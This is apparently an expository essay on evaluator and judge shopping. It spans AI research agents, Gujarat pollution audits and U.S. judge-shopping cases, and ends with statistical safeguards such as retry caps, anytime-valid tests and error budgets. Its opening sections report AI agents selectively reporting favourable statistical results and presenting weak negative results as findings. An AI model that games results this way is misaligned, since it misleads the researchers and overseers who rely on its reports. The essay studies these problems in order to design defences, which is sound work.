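The same agent can select heavily on one task and not on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect. But when Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", Sonnet kept to one specification whether or not the result was favorable. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". On the same task, Luna chose its reported analysis 1.72 times as often when the result was favorable as it did overall. Disguising the data made almost no difference to Sonnet's behavior, which suggests that it wasn't just following a known analysis, although it mentioned the original study in about 19% of its logs.

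In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for welfare. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report. On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Part of the agents' gap remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Results about AI behavior like these can go out of date within months.

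Most of these analyses looked acceptable on their own. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Luna no longer followed the assigned opinion, but it still searched for significant results on the simulated trials.

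This difference affects whether selection can be detected. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. Luna's think-tank finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the replays had shown that Luna selected it partly for its result. An agent that picks the clearest of several similar estimates won't necessarily end up with an unusual one.

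*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a case study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), found that agents abandoned attractive claims. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and $3,000 for model use. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and later presented negative results from small datasets as substantive findings. The papers' original authors firmly rejected both submissions. The research was poor, but the agents didn't keep searching until something impressive appeared. Two projects can't show how common this behavior is, and a repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

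### Choosing the judge

In these experiments, agents chose among model variants, candidate experiments or statistical analyses. None of the experiments gave an agent a list of evaluators and let it keep the most favorable verdict. They are good evidence that some agents select on results when they can, but they don't establish that agents would look for a lenient judge, or how quickly they would find one. The small simulations of agents choosing parents or teachers, described earlier, come closer to testing this but use much simpler agents.

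In the closest test here, Luo and colleagues asked two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, to pick four benchmarks from 20 whose difficulty was hidden. When The AI Scientist v2 saw no earlier results, 18% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. When it could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% did. This looks like a preference for easy benchmarks, but a high previous score is also harder to beat, so the reason for the shift is unclear. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were.

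The agents in the case study by Kirgis and colleagues had several reviewers because they were instructed to consult both another AI agent and outside reviewing tools. Across dozens of rounds, their own AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Because no review recommended acceptance, the study couldn't show whether the agents would have stopped at the first favorable one.

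Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that AI reviewers can be more favorable to a claim that follows a denial than to the same claim in a fresh request. An appeal to an AI reviewer is therefore not an independent redraw.

Developers of AI scientist systems can also shop for evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. This helps the developer because reviewers disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

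The developers of The AI Scientist v2 entered three papers at a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The number of entries is public, so readers can allow for it. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem by using fixed assignment, naming each paper's original authors as the evaluators. Those authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but neither the agents nor their developers could replace them after a bad review.

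## Auditors and courts: a field experiment and the public record

Unlike the AI agents in the last section, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could choose from a list of evaluators. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and the plant hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to find out what happens when a lottery picks the auditor instead (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

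The old system's rules let the regulator decertify an auditor for false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while visiting a typical textile plant and analysing the samples would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

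### A lottery for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 under new rules and 240 under the old ones. In 2009 and 2010, each of the 233 plants had to accept an auditor chosen by lottery. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, and the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

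Late in the second year, the same engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings across eight air and water pollutants.

| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
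| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without standing out. The engineers found only 19% in that range. They found 59% above the limit, compared with the auditors' 7%. Plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and may have run more cleanly that day, but that wouldn't explain why auditors charged less than the sampling cost.

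Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants the lottery gave it than at plants that had hired it. (When Duflo and colleagues also subtract the engineers' readings, to allow for differences in real pollution, the effect points the same way but is no longer statistically significant.)

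The earlier calculations show how much an agent gains by searching for a lenient evaluator when leniency is a stable trait. In Gujarat, leniency seems to have depended largely on who paid the auditor. A plant hardly needed to search, because any auditor who wanted to be rehired had a reason to report what the plant wanted. Letting agents choose can therefore make the whole pool more lenient, which is worse than letting them pick the most lenient member of an honest pool.

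### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 lower, while the 0.05 difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, also within the range of chance, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They did so because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore risked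 very little from an honest report.

The average reduction depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings are genuine, since those plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

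The lottery also didn't force plants to submit their audits. Each year, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group filed none, some because they had closed or disputed that they needed one. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were staying out of the audit system, a way to avoid a bad result without choosing their auditor.

### Several reforms in one package

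Every plant under the new rules got the lottery, the central fund and the checks together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment did by itself. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they had too few plants to test each part separately.

Their indirect evidence suggests that the other parts also contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect pay. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules. The bonus can't explain the whole increase, since auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first season. But the lottery, the higher fee and the checks all started that season, so the early increase doesn't show which of them mattered.

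Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, checks give only a weak incentive for honesty, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If a lottery assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover sampling, they still have a reason not to sample. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the work, auditors can skip the sampling and keep the money, or accept a bribe. This argument is convincing as economics, but the experiment didn't test it. The Gujarat results are evidence for random assignment combined with independent pay and verification, not for random assignment alone.

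### When the lottery has one ticket

American federal judges earn the same salary whoever wins, which serves the same purpose as Gujarat's central fund. Random assignment is less secure in these courts because federal law doesn't require it, as Nair (2025) explains in *Get in, Litigants*, and lets each district decide how to divide its cases.

Single-judge divisions let people in remote areas appear before a local judge, but they also let a plaintiff pick the judge. The four federal districts in Texas have 27 divisions. One judge receives every case in Amarillo, and another receives every case in Wichita Falls.

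Texas has used this systematically. It sued the federal government more than fifty times between January 2021 and October 2024, and filed nearly two thirds of those suits in divisions where a single judge heard at least 95% of the cases. Two days after President Biden took office, Texas filed one of the first suits in Victoria, challenging a pause on deportations. The case was certain to go to Judge Drew Tipton, who blocked the policy nationwide. When the judge in a later case asked why Texas had filed in Victoria, its lawyer answered, "because of our experience with you".

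Nair distinguishes this from forum shopping, in which a plaintiff chooses a favorable court without knowing which of its judges will hear the case. When Hawaii sued over President Trump's travel ban in its home district, it still had an even chance of drawing a Republican-appointed judge. Forum shopping gives the plaintiff an advantage by changing the pool of possible judges. Filing in Victoria also removes the random draw, so the plaintiff knows which judge will hear the case.

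Federal lawyers have asked Texas judges to transfer such cases, usually without success. The judge the plaintiff picked rules on the request, and no law forbids plaintiffs from picking their judge.

### The policy of March 2024

Some districts had already closed this gap. *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023), by a law professor and the Brennan Center for Justice, lists several. The Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri draw from all their judges wherever the plaintiff files. After complaints about patent suits in its Waco division, the Western District of Texas did the same for those suits. Since July 25, 2022, it has drawn the judge for each new one from a pool of twelve, so a plaintiff has roughly one chance in twelve of getting a particular judge in the pool.

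The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, tried to extend this approach on March 12, 2024. According to U.S. Courts, its policy calls for drawing a judge at random from the whole district whenever a civil suit asks a court to block or compel state or federal action. The Conference reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling affects a whole state or the whole country. Other suits can stay with a division's only judge. The policy therefore doesn't cover ordinary patent disputes between companies, although complaints about patent cases prompted the Conference's review.

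A policy of this kind depends on the districts to carry it out. Mehta, in *New Policy Aims to Curb 'Judge Shopping'*, reports that two conservative appeals judges objected at once, one arguing that a statute gives district courts control over their own cases. Eight days after the announcement, the law professor Josh Blackman (2024), in *Progressive Lawyers Engage In Actual Judge Shopping In Alabama*, called the policy "all-but-dead". Nearly a year later, Nair still described Amarillo as sending every case to one judge. So the same kind of suit is assigned by lottery in New York's northern district but goes to a single judge in Amarillo.

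Shanor and the Brennan Center had asked for a firmer measure, a federal rule of procedure setting a minimum of randomness for every district. But neither the rule nor the policy would stop a party from drawing more than one judge. Blackman points out that someone could file the same complaint in several districts and hope to draw a favorable judge in one of them. Each draw would be fair, but the party could keep the suit with the judge it liked best and drop the others, which would make the outcome a best-of-n choice.

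### Eight assignments in ten days

The best-documented case of redrawing comes from Alabama. In April 2022 the state made it a crime, effective May 8, to give minors puberty blockers or hormones as treatment for gender transition. Two teams of lawyers sued separately to block the law. The state's chief judges later asked three federal judges, Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, to investigate what the lawyers did next. Their *Final Report of Inquiry* (2023) reconstructs the events from court records and the sworn testimony of all 39 lawyers involved.

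The first suit, *Ladinsky*, was in Alabama's Northern District and the second, *Walker*, in its Middle District. A third, *Eknes-Tucker*, came later, and Blackman's chronology gives its details.

| Suit | Judge | How the case reached the judge | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ladinsky* | Manasco | Random draw | The judge stepped aside the same day |
| *Ladinsky* | Cornelius | Random draw | Not all parties consented to a magistrate judge |
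| *Ladinsky* | Axon | Random draw | The judge transferred it to Burke |
| *Walker* | Marks | Random draw | The judge transferred it to the other district |
| *Walker* | Burke | Random draw | The plaintiffs dropped it |
| *Ladinsky* | Burke | Transfer from Axon | The plaintiffs dropped it |
| *Eknes-Tucker* | Huffaker | Random draw | The judge transferred it to Burke |
| *Eknes-Tucker* | Burke | Transfer from Huffaker | Burke decided the request to block the law |

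Before they tried to avoid a judge, the *Walker* lawyers tried to get their case assigned to Judge Myron Thompson. They marked it as related to an earlier transgender rights case that he had decided in the plaintiffs' favor. The court had closed that case more than a year before, though an appeal was pending. When the random draw assigned their case to Chief Judge Marks, they asked for it to be reassigned to Thompson, and one of them telephoned Thompson's chambers. They withdrew the request once it was clear that their case would move to the Northern District.

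On Friday, April 15, the draw there assigned *Walker* to Judge Liles Burke. At 4:41 that afternoon, Judge Axon, who was in the middle of a long criminal trial, transferred *Ladinsky* to Burke as well. The *Walker* plaintiffs dropped their suit at 6:24, and the *Ladinsky* plaintiffs dropped theirs at 6:33.

The *Walker* team gave up. The *Ladinsky* lawyers told the press the next day that they would refile immediately, and on April 19 they filed *Eknes-Tucker* in the Middle District with new plaintiffs. According to the investigators' report, as Blackman quotes it, they wanted new plaintiffs because they were "concerned that they would be accused of judge shopping" if they used the same ones. Refiling gained them nothing, because Judge Huffaker sent the case to Burke a day later.

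Burke then ruled in the lawyers' favor and blocked the main part of the law. They had thought their chances before him were "slim to none", according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. They had given up four days to escape him, with less than a month left before the law took effect.

### Whether the rules allowed it

Both teams used Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a plaintiff drop a suit at an early stage by filing a notice, without asking the judge. Mehta writes that the dismissals were "with prejudice", which would have barred the plaintiffs from suing again on the same claims, but this is almost certainly a mistake. A notice under this rule is without prejudice unless it says otherwise, and the lawyers would hardly have announced an immediate return to court if they had just barred their clients from suing again.

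Under the same rule, a plaintiff who drops the same claim by notice a second time loses it. Each plaintiff can therefore redraw the judge only once this way, but lawyers who can find new plaintiffs can start again with a new one.

Proctor and colleagues concluded "without reservation" that certain lawyers had set out to get around the random draw. They found that eleven lawyers had committed misconduct and passed the matter to Burke. In February 2025 Burke publicly reprimanded two of the *Ladinsky* lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not suspend them from practice. He reprimanded a *Walker* lawyer and imposed a $5,000 fine for a different offence, misleading the investigators about the call to Thompson's chambers. The other eight received no sanctions.

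According to Mehta, the lawyers accepted the facts in the investigators' report but disputed the legal conclusions. Their main defense is that Rule 41 gave them the right to drop a suit for any reason. Two of them told the federal appeals court in January 2026 that the judges were trying to "rewrite" the rules (Maher, 2026, *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*). Seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law doesn't forbid the practice and that the sanctions could deter lawyers from unpaid work (Arnold, 2025, *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions*).

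The lawyers have also said that they only wanted a randomly assigned judge, a claim the Alabama judges reject in Boysen (2025), *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told*. The claim has some merit for *Ladinsky*, because Axon was drawn at random and Burke got the case by transfer. The lawyers testified that they hadn't known about Axon's criminal trial, so the transfer may have looked odd to them. But Burke had been assigned the parallel case at random, and as the earlier calculations showed, asking for a new random judge because of who the current judge is biases the outcome.

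Law Dork's *LGBTQ advocates fight sanctions threat in wake of federal judges' slanted report* notes that Republican presidents had appointed all three investigators, and that the lawyers said the inquiry violated their right to due process. The judge who decided on the sanctions was the one the lawyers had tried to avoid, which is a reason to be cautious about his account of their motives, though not about the times on the court's docket.

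Prosecutors indicted the *Walker* lawyer in August 2025 on a charge of making a false statement. By June 2026 a judge had dismissed the indictment in a sealed order, which Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reported, citing a defense filing. The motion that led to the order will stay sealed for a year, according to Law360's *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year*, so the reason for the dismissal is not public. The charge concerned only what the lawyer had told the investigators, so its dismissal doesn't affect the findings about judge-shopping.

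### Vetoes, and the cases nobody notices

Redrawing is an old problem, and parties can also remove a judge by hiring a lawyer whose ties to the judge would oblige the judge to step aside. Courts can respond by disqualifying the lawyer instead. Proctor and colleagues cite a 2000 decision in which the federal appeals court in New York did so to preserve "the neutral and random assignment of judges to cases". They also rely on a 2003 decision in a case where the trial judge had held a hearing on why the telephone company BellSouth had hired a particular law firm, and on whether the plaintiffs' lawyers had falsely called their suit related to another one to reach a judge they wanted.

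The decisions they cite go back to 1983 and come from several parts of the country. They show that lawyers use these methods, but they give almost no evidence of how often. The Alabama lawyers attracted attention because two teams dropped their suits nine minutes apart, hours after learning the judge's name, and one then announced its plans to the press. A lawyer who waits a week and says nothing looks like one whose client has changed their mind. Blackman believes that many such lawyers are never caught, which is plausible, but nobody can count them from published decisions.

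Court records could give a better estimate where the lottery works. A fair draw gives each judge a similar mix of cases, so plaintiffs should drop suits in the first few days about equally often whoever the judge is. If they drop suits much more often after drawing certain judges, some plaintiffs are probably shopping for a judge. Comparing rulings across judges would also show how much the judges differ, and so how much a plaintiff could gain from a redraw.

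Single-judge divisions don't allow this comparison. Texas has won many of the suits it filed in them, but it chose which suits to bring, and no other judge in the division received a similar set. Its record therefore doesn't show whether it won because the judge was sympathetic or because the case was strong. In Alabama, the lawyers wrongly predicted what the judge would do, and nobody can know how Thompson, Axon or Huffaker would have ruled.

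## Rules that keep the guarantee when asking again is allowed

Banning second judgments protects a fair draw but leaves real mistakes uncorrected. Other rules allow further judgments but limit what an agent can gain from them. Some of these keep the average score close to right, while others only limit how often bad work passes.

### Returning every retry to the same evaluator

The simplest rule sends every retry back to the evaluator who answered first. Suppose a lottery picks the evaluator, and the agent asks that evaluator several times and keeps the best answer. In the earlier model of a score, the expected result is

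$$E\big[\max_r\,(q + L + e_r)\big] = q + E[L] + E\big[\max_r e_r\big]$$

The lottery settled the leniency $L$ before the first answer, so the agent can select only for noise, and the expected value of $L$ is still zero. In the running example, taking the better of two answers from the same evaluator gains 5.6 points, compared with 8.0 if the second comes from a new evaluator. If the organiser averages the same evaluator's two answers instead, an agent that retries whenever the first score is below the work's quality gains only 1.4 points.

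Mississippi's courts apply this rule when they send a refiled case back to its original judge. The counterfactual remedy for agents that learn their goals goes further, because the named evaluator's answer counts even if the agent never asks for it.

The rule disadvantages whoever drew an unfavourable evaluator. The strict Thai examiner would probably give the contested essay 1 out of 10 again, whatever colleagues thought of it. The rule also rewards an agent for learning one evaluator's tastes and revising its work to suit them. The organiser needs to name each evaluator's successor in advance. Otherwise an agent can get a new draw by making its evaluator unavailable, as some litigants have done through their choice of lawyer.

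### Recording every draw and counting every answer

If the agent decides when to stop, averaging every answer leaves a small bias, as the earlier calculations showed. The bias comes from dividing by the number of answers, which depends on when the agent stopped. Before that division, the expected total error is zero however the agent decides when to stop, because each new answer has an expected error of zero whatever the agent has already seen.

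Suppose the agent asks a second random evaluator only when the first score is too low. High first scores contribute +5.6 points to the expected total error and low ones contribute −5.6, so the total is zero. But the organiser divides the total by one when the first score is high and by two when it is low, which leaves 5.6 − 2.8 = 2.8 points of bias. Averaging all the answers therefore removes about two thirds of the 8.0 points that the agent would gain by keeping the better score.

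This works only if the record is complete, and complete records are unusually hard to get for AI experiments. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run takes seconds, costs pennies and often leaves no trace in the published paper. To show how much this matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether an irrelevant number mentioned first sways language models. Depending on the version, the results showed a strong effect, no effect or a strong effect in the opposite direction.

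Vaccaro proposes that researchers file a public plan before the experiment. In it, they name the exact version of any AI evaluator, limit retries and specify which answers they will exclude. They must also disclose pilot runs, because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected result.

Excluding failures can bias a test while looking like routine cleanup. In their study of skill registries, Chettupalli and Dingari also simulated an examiner who discards some of a useless skill's failures as if the software had crashed. Discarding 5% of the failures raised the skill's chance of passing from 2.9% to 3.7%, and discarding 20% raised it to 9.9%.

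### Capping attempts and raising the pass mark

A cap on attempts limits the damage without any averaging. The essay worth 60 points that needs 75 to pass has a 27% chance of passing with two attempts, compared with 54% with five. The organiser can also allow five attempts and keep the chance at 14%, the same as for a single attempt, by raising the pass mark to 86.

That correction assumes everyone uses all five attempts. An essay worth 85 would have passed at the old mark 76% of the time. At the new mark it passes 46% of the time on one attempt and 95% within five, so the higher mark penalises people who ask only once.

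Without a cap on attempts, the guarantee depends entirely on the pass mark. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who can submit a paper to a prestigious conference any number of times. Acceptance there is worth $V$, and publishing in a venue that accepts everything is worth 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any later acceptance by $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient authors. In the basic model, authors know the quality of their papers exactly, but reviewers observe it with some noise.

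Let $P$ be a paper's chance of acceptance in one round. An author who is rejected can still take the safe venue next round, which is then worth $\eta$. Trying once is better than taking the safe venue now if $PV + (1-P)\eta$ is more than 1, which means

$$P > \frac{1-\eta}{V-\eta}$$

With $V = 5$ and $\eta = 0.7$, any paper with more than a 7% chance of acceptance is worth submitting. After a rejection, the author faces the same choice with the same chance, so the author resubmits until the conference accepts the paper. The real standard is therefore the quality at which a paper has a 7% chance per round. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the stated and real standards the resubmission gap.

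In the simplest case, one reviewer scores each submission. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap is $z\sigma$, where $z$ is chosen so that a random draw falls more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean with probability $(1-\eta)/(V-\eta)$. The table applies this formula to the running example, for a conference that wants only papers worth at least 60.

| Conditions | Lowest chance worth trying | Pass mark needed | Average submissions for a paper worth 70 |
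|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 14.1 points, $V = 5$, $\eta = 0.7$ | 7.0% | 81 | 4.5 |
| Half the noise | 7.0% | 70 | 2.1 |
| More prestige ($V = 10$) | 3.2% | 86 | 7.9 |
| More patience ($\eta = 0.9$) | 2.4% | 88 | 9.7 |

Noisier reviews widen the gap because weak papers get lucky more often. A more prestigious conference or more patient authors also widen it, because authors will then submit papers with a smaller chance of acceptance. Zhang and colleagues call the result the resubmission paradox, in which the conference may reject most papers in any one round but eventually accepts every paper that authors submit.

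Shrinkage corrects a score that someone has already selected, whereas a higher pass mark deters people with weak papers from applying. The deterrent works only if applicants mind delay. For an author with $\eta = 0.999$, who hardly minds waiting, the pass mark would have to be 109 out of 100. A high pass mark is therefore a poor defence against software that can retry in seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also find that a cap on resubmissions doesn't change which papers authors submit, because, as the calculation above shows, the condition for trying once is the same as the condition for trying indefinitely. But the cap does change which papers get in. With a pass mark of 81 and a limit of three submissions, the conference rejects about 80% of papers worth exactly 60, but also 47% of those worth 70, which it wanted to accept.

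The main drawback of a high pass mark is extra reviewing, because papers just above the real standard are resubmitted many times. Better reviews help more than additional ones. In a version of the model with only good and bad papers and three reviews per round, raising reviewers' accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the average number of reviews per paper from about 6.7 to 3.4.

The trade-off gets worse when authors are unsure of their papers' quality. Zhang and colleagues simulated this case using review data from ICLR, a machine learning conference. A well-chosen pass mark still achieved at least 94% of the best possible quality, but required up to 1.8 times as many reviews as when authors judged their own papers perfectly.

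### Letting past reviews follow the work

A conference can also require authors to include earlier reviews when they resubmit. Each new round then adds to the evidence about a paper instead of replacing it. Zhang and colleagues find that keeping earlier reviews can reduce reviewing, though sometimes only slightly, without lowering quality. They call this part of their analysis preliminary, and it covers only the model with good and bad papers.

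Bartneck, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process*, go further and remove the redraw. In their simulation, authors send papers to a central office and rank their preferred journals. The office arranges one set of reviews, every journal reads it, and an algorithm matches papers to journals using both sides' rankings. Trying another journal no longer produces new reviewers, and the matches are just as good with far fewer reviews and much shorter delays. The drawback is that if a paper gets unlucky reviews, every journal sees them.

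### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Fixing the number of judgments in advance can waste effort when the answer becomes clear early. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate regardless of when or how someone decides to stop.

Suppose a registry wants to know whether a skill helps an AI agent. The agent attempts each test task twice, once with the skill and once without, and the registry counts only the tasks where exactly one attempt passes. If the skill has no effect, it wins each of these tasks with probability one half. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and always stakes half of the money on the skill, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The registry admits the skill if the money ever reaches 20 dollars. Eight straight wins from the start would be enough.

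For a useless skill, this is a fair game, so the gambler has 1 dollar on average whatever stopping rule they use. If the money reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped at that point would average more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 dollar, which is impossible. A useless skill therefore passes at most 5% of the time, even if the examiner checks after every task. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result, and it gives a threshold of $1/\alpha$ for an error rate of $\alpha$.

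*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor AI agents. Another model scores each step, and the test stops a run once there is enough evidence that it will fail. The $1/\alpha$ threshold isn't exact here because the method has to estimate how scores differ between successful and failed runs, so *E-valuator* sets the threshold from past successful runs instead.

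Chettupalli and Dingari's exam uses a more efficient way of choosing the stakes and a second bet that ends the exam when a skill looks useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a skill that raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, it needs 148 tasks on average, compared with 137 for an ordinary fixed-size test. It uses 227 tasks on a useless skill, compared with 137 for the fixed-size test. It tends to stop after a lucky run, so it overstates the benefit of skills it admits. For skills with a true benefit of 5 points, the reported benefit is 67% too high on average.

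With such a test, an organiser can let an agent request more judgments of the same work as often as it likes, as long as every judgment adds to the same running bet. A revised version needs a new bet that starts from 1 dollar, so an agent gets a new chance with each revision.

### One error budget for all attempts

An error budget limits the total chance that any useless version passes. The organiser chooses an overall limit, such as 5%, and divides it among all the attempts that one agent might make. If attempt $k$ has an error rate of at most $a_k$, the chance that at least one useless version passes can't exceed

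$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + \dots$$

This holds even if the agent chooses each version after studying the earlier results, provided that each exam uses new tasks and keeps its own error rate. The total chance of error stays at or below 5%, even with unlimited attempts.

In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations without the budget, a useless skill had a 12.7% chance of passing at least once in 5 submissions and a 42.4% chance in 20. Spreading the budget over the skill's resubmissions cut the chance in 20 submissions to 2.4%.

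The error rates must fall fast enough that their sum over all attempts is finite. Suppose a registry sets the rate at 5% divided by the attempt number, exams are independent, and a useless skill passes each exam with exactly the allowed probability. These rates fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The skill has a 23% chance of passing within 100 attempts, and with unlimited attempts it is certain to pass eventually. To keep the total risk at 5%, the error rates of independent exams can add up to at most about 5.1%.

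Chettupalli and Dingari make the rate for attempt $k$ proportional to $1/k^{1.6}$, which has a finite sum. The table shows the rates and, based on published test results, roughly how many tasks a typical helpful skill needs in order to pass. With the whole 5% available, the skill would need about 49 tasks.

| Attempt | Largest chance that a useless version passes | Tasks a helpful version needs |
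|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 63 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 81 |
| 10 | 0.055% | 124 |
| 20 | 0.018% | 142 |

The tenth attempt has an error rate about 40 times lower than the first, but it needs only about twice as many tasks. The number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the strictness because a helpful skill multiplies the gambler's money as the exam goes on.

### What the budget costs an honest author

An honest author may also need several attempts before producing a version that helps. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the first helpful version arrives at attempt $k$, and let $K$ measure how much evidence one task provides that the skill helps. Compared with an exam that ignores resubmission, the helpful version needs at least about

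$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{1}{\pi_k}$$

extra tasks on average. The sum is the entropy of the number of attempts, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If every honest author succeeded on the first attempt, the entropy would be zero and the registry could spend the whole budget on that attempt. If authors might need anywhere from one attempt to twenty, the registry has to keep some of the budget for each.

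By the logarithm above, giving attempt $k$ a share $q_k$ of the budget adds about $\log(1/q_k)/K$ tasks to that exam. The average number of extra tasks is lowest when each attempt's share equals the probability that an honest author will need it, and the minimum is the entropy of those probabilities divided by $K$. For the typical skill in the table, if authors need three attempts on average, with the same chance of success each time, the minimum is 31 extra tasks. The $1/k^{1.6}$ schedule adds 35, so a registry loses little by not knowing the probabilities.

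Chettupalli and Dingari prove that no rule that fixes its exams in advance can do better, apart from small constants. They don't rule out methods that need fewer tasks because they carry evidence from one version to the next. The formula leaves out the tasks used to test the useless versions, and there are usually more of these in total than there are tasks in the exam that the helpful version passes.

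The budget adds almost nothing to the cost in a registry that also limits the share of useless skills among those it admits. This second safeguard gets stricter as the registry runs more exams. For skills first attempted after 50 or more exams, it was stricter than the budget in all but 0.52% of simulated exams, and the choice of budget schedule changed the cost by less than 0.5%.

Resubmission protection adds almost no burden in that case because authors already bear the heavy burden of the other safeguard. For a skill that raises the pass rate by 10 points, the average exam grew from 437 tasks when the registry was new to 498 after 2,000 exams. The skill's chance of admission fell from 72% to 55% because each exam stopped at 600 tasks.

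Very helpful skills did not have this problem. In a live test with Claude Haiku 5.5, Chettupalli and Dingari submitted a useless skill first and a helpful one as the second attempt. The helpful skill passed after 28 tasks, and the model got every task right with the skill and wrong without it. This was an easy case, because they had designed the tasks around conventions that only the helpful skill explained.

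### Draws that everyone can check afterwards

These rules assume that nobody can predict or manipulate the draw. Outsiders can verify this through commit-and-reveal, which uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file or number. The code doesn't reveal the original, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the original.

In Chettupalli and Dingari's version, the registry first records the fingerprint of the submitted skill. The examiner then picks a secret number and publishes its fingerprint together with the exam's rules. Next, a public service releases a random number that nobody could have known earlier. The examiner combines the two numbers into a seed that determines the test tasks. After the exam, the examiner discloses the secret number so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The same method could draw evaluators from a pool.

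The author submits the skill before the seed exists, so the skill can't be tailored to the tasks. Once the public number appears, the author still can't work out the tasks without the examiner's secret. The examiner commits to that secret before seeing the public number, so they can't try several secrets and pick the one that gives the easiest tasks. However, an examiner can still defeat the method by leaking the secret to the author.

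One of Chettupalli and Dingari's live tests showed why two sources of randomness are useful. A step run by mistake disclosed the examiner's secret nine seconds before the public number appeared. Nobody could have calculated the tasks at that point, because half of the seed didn't exist yet.

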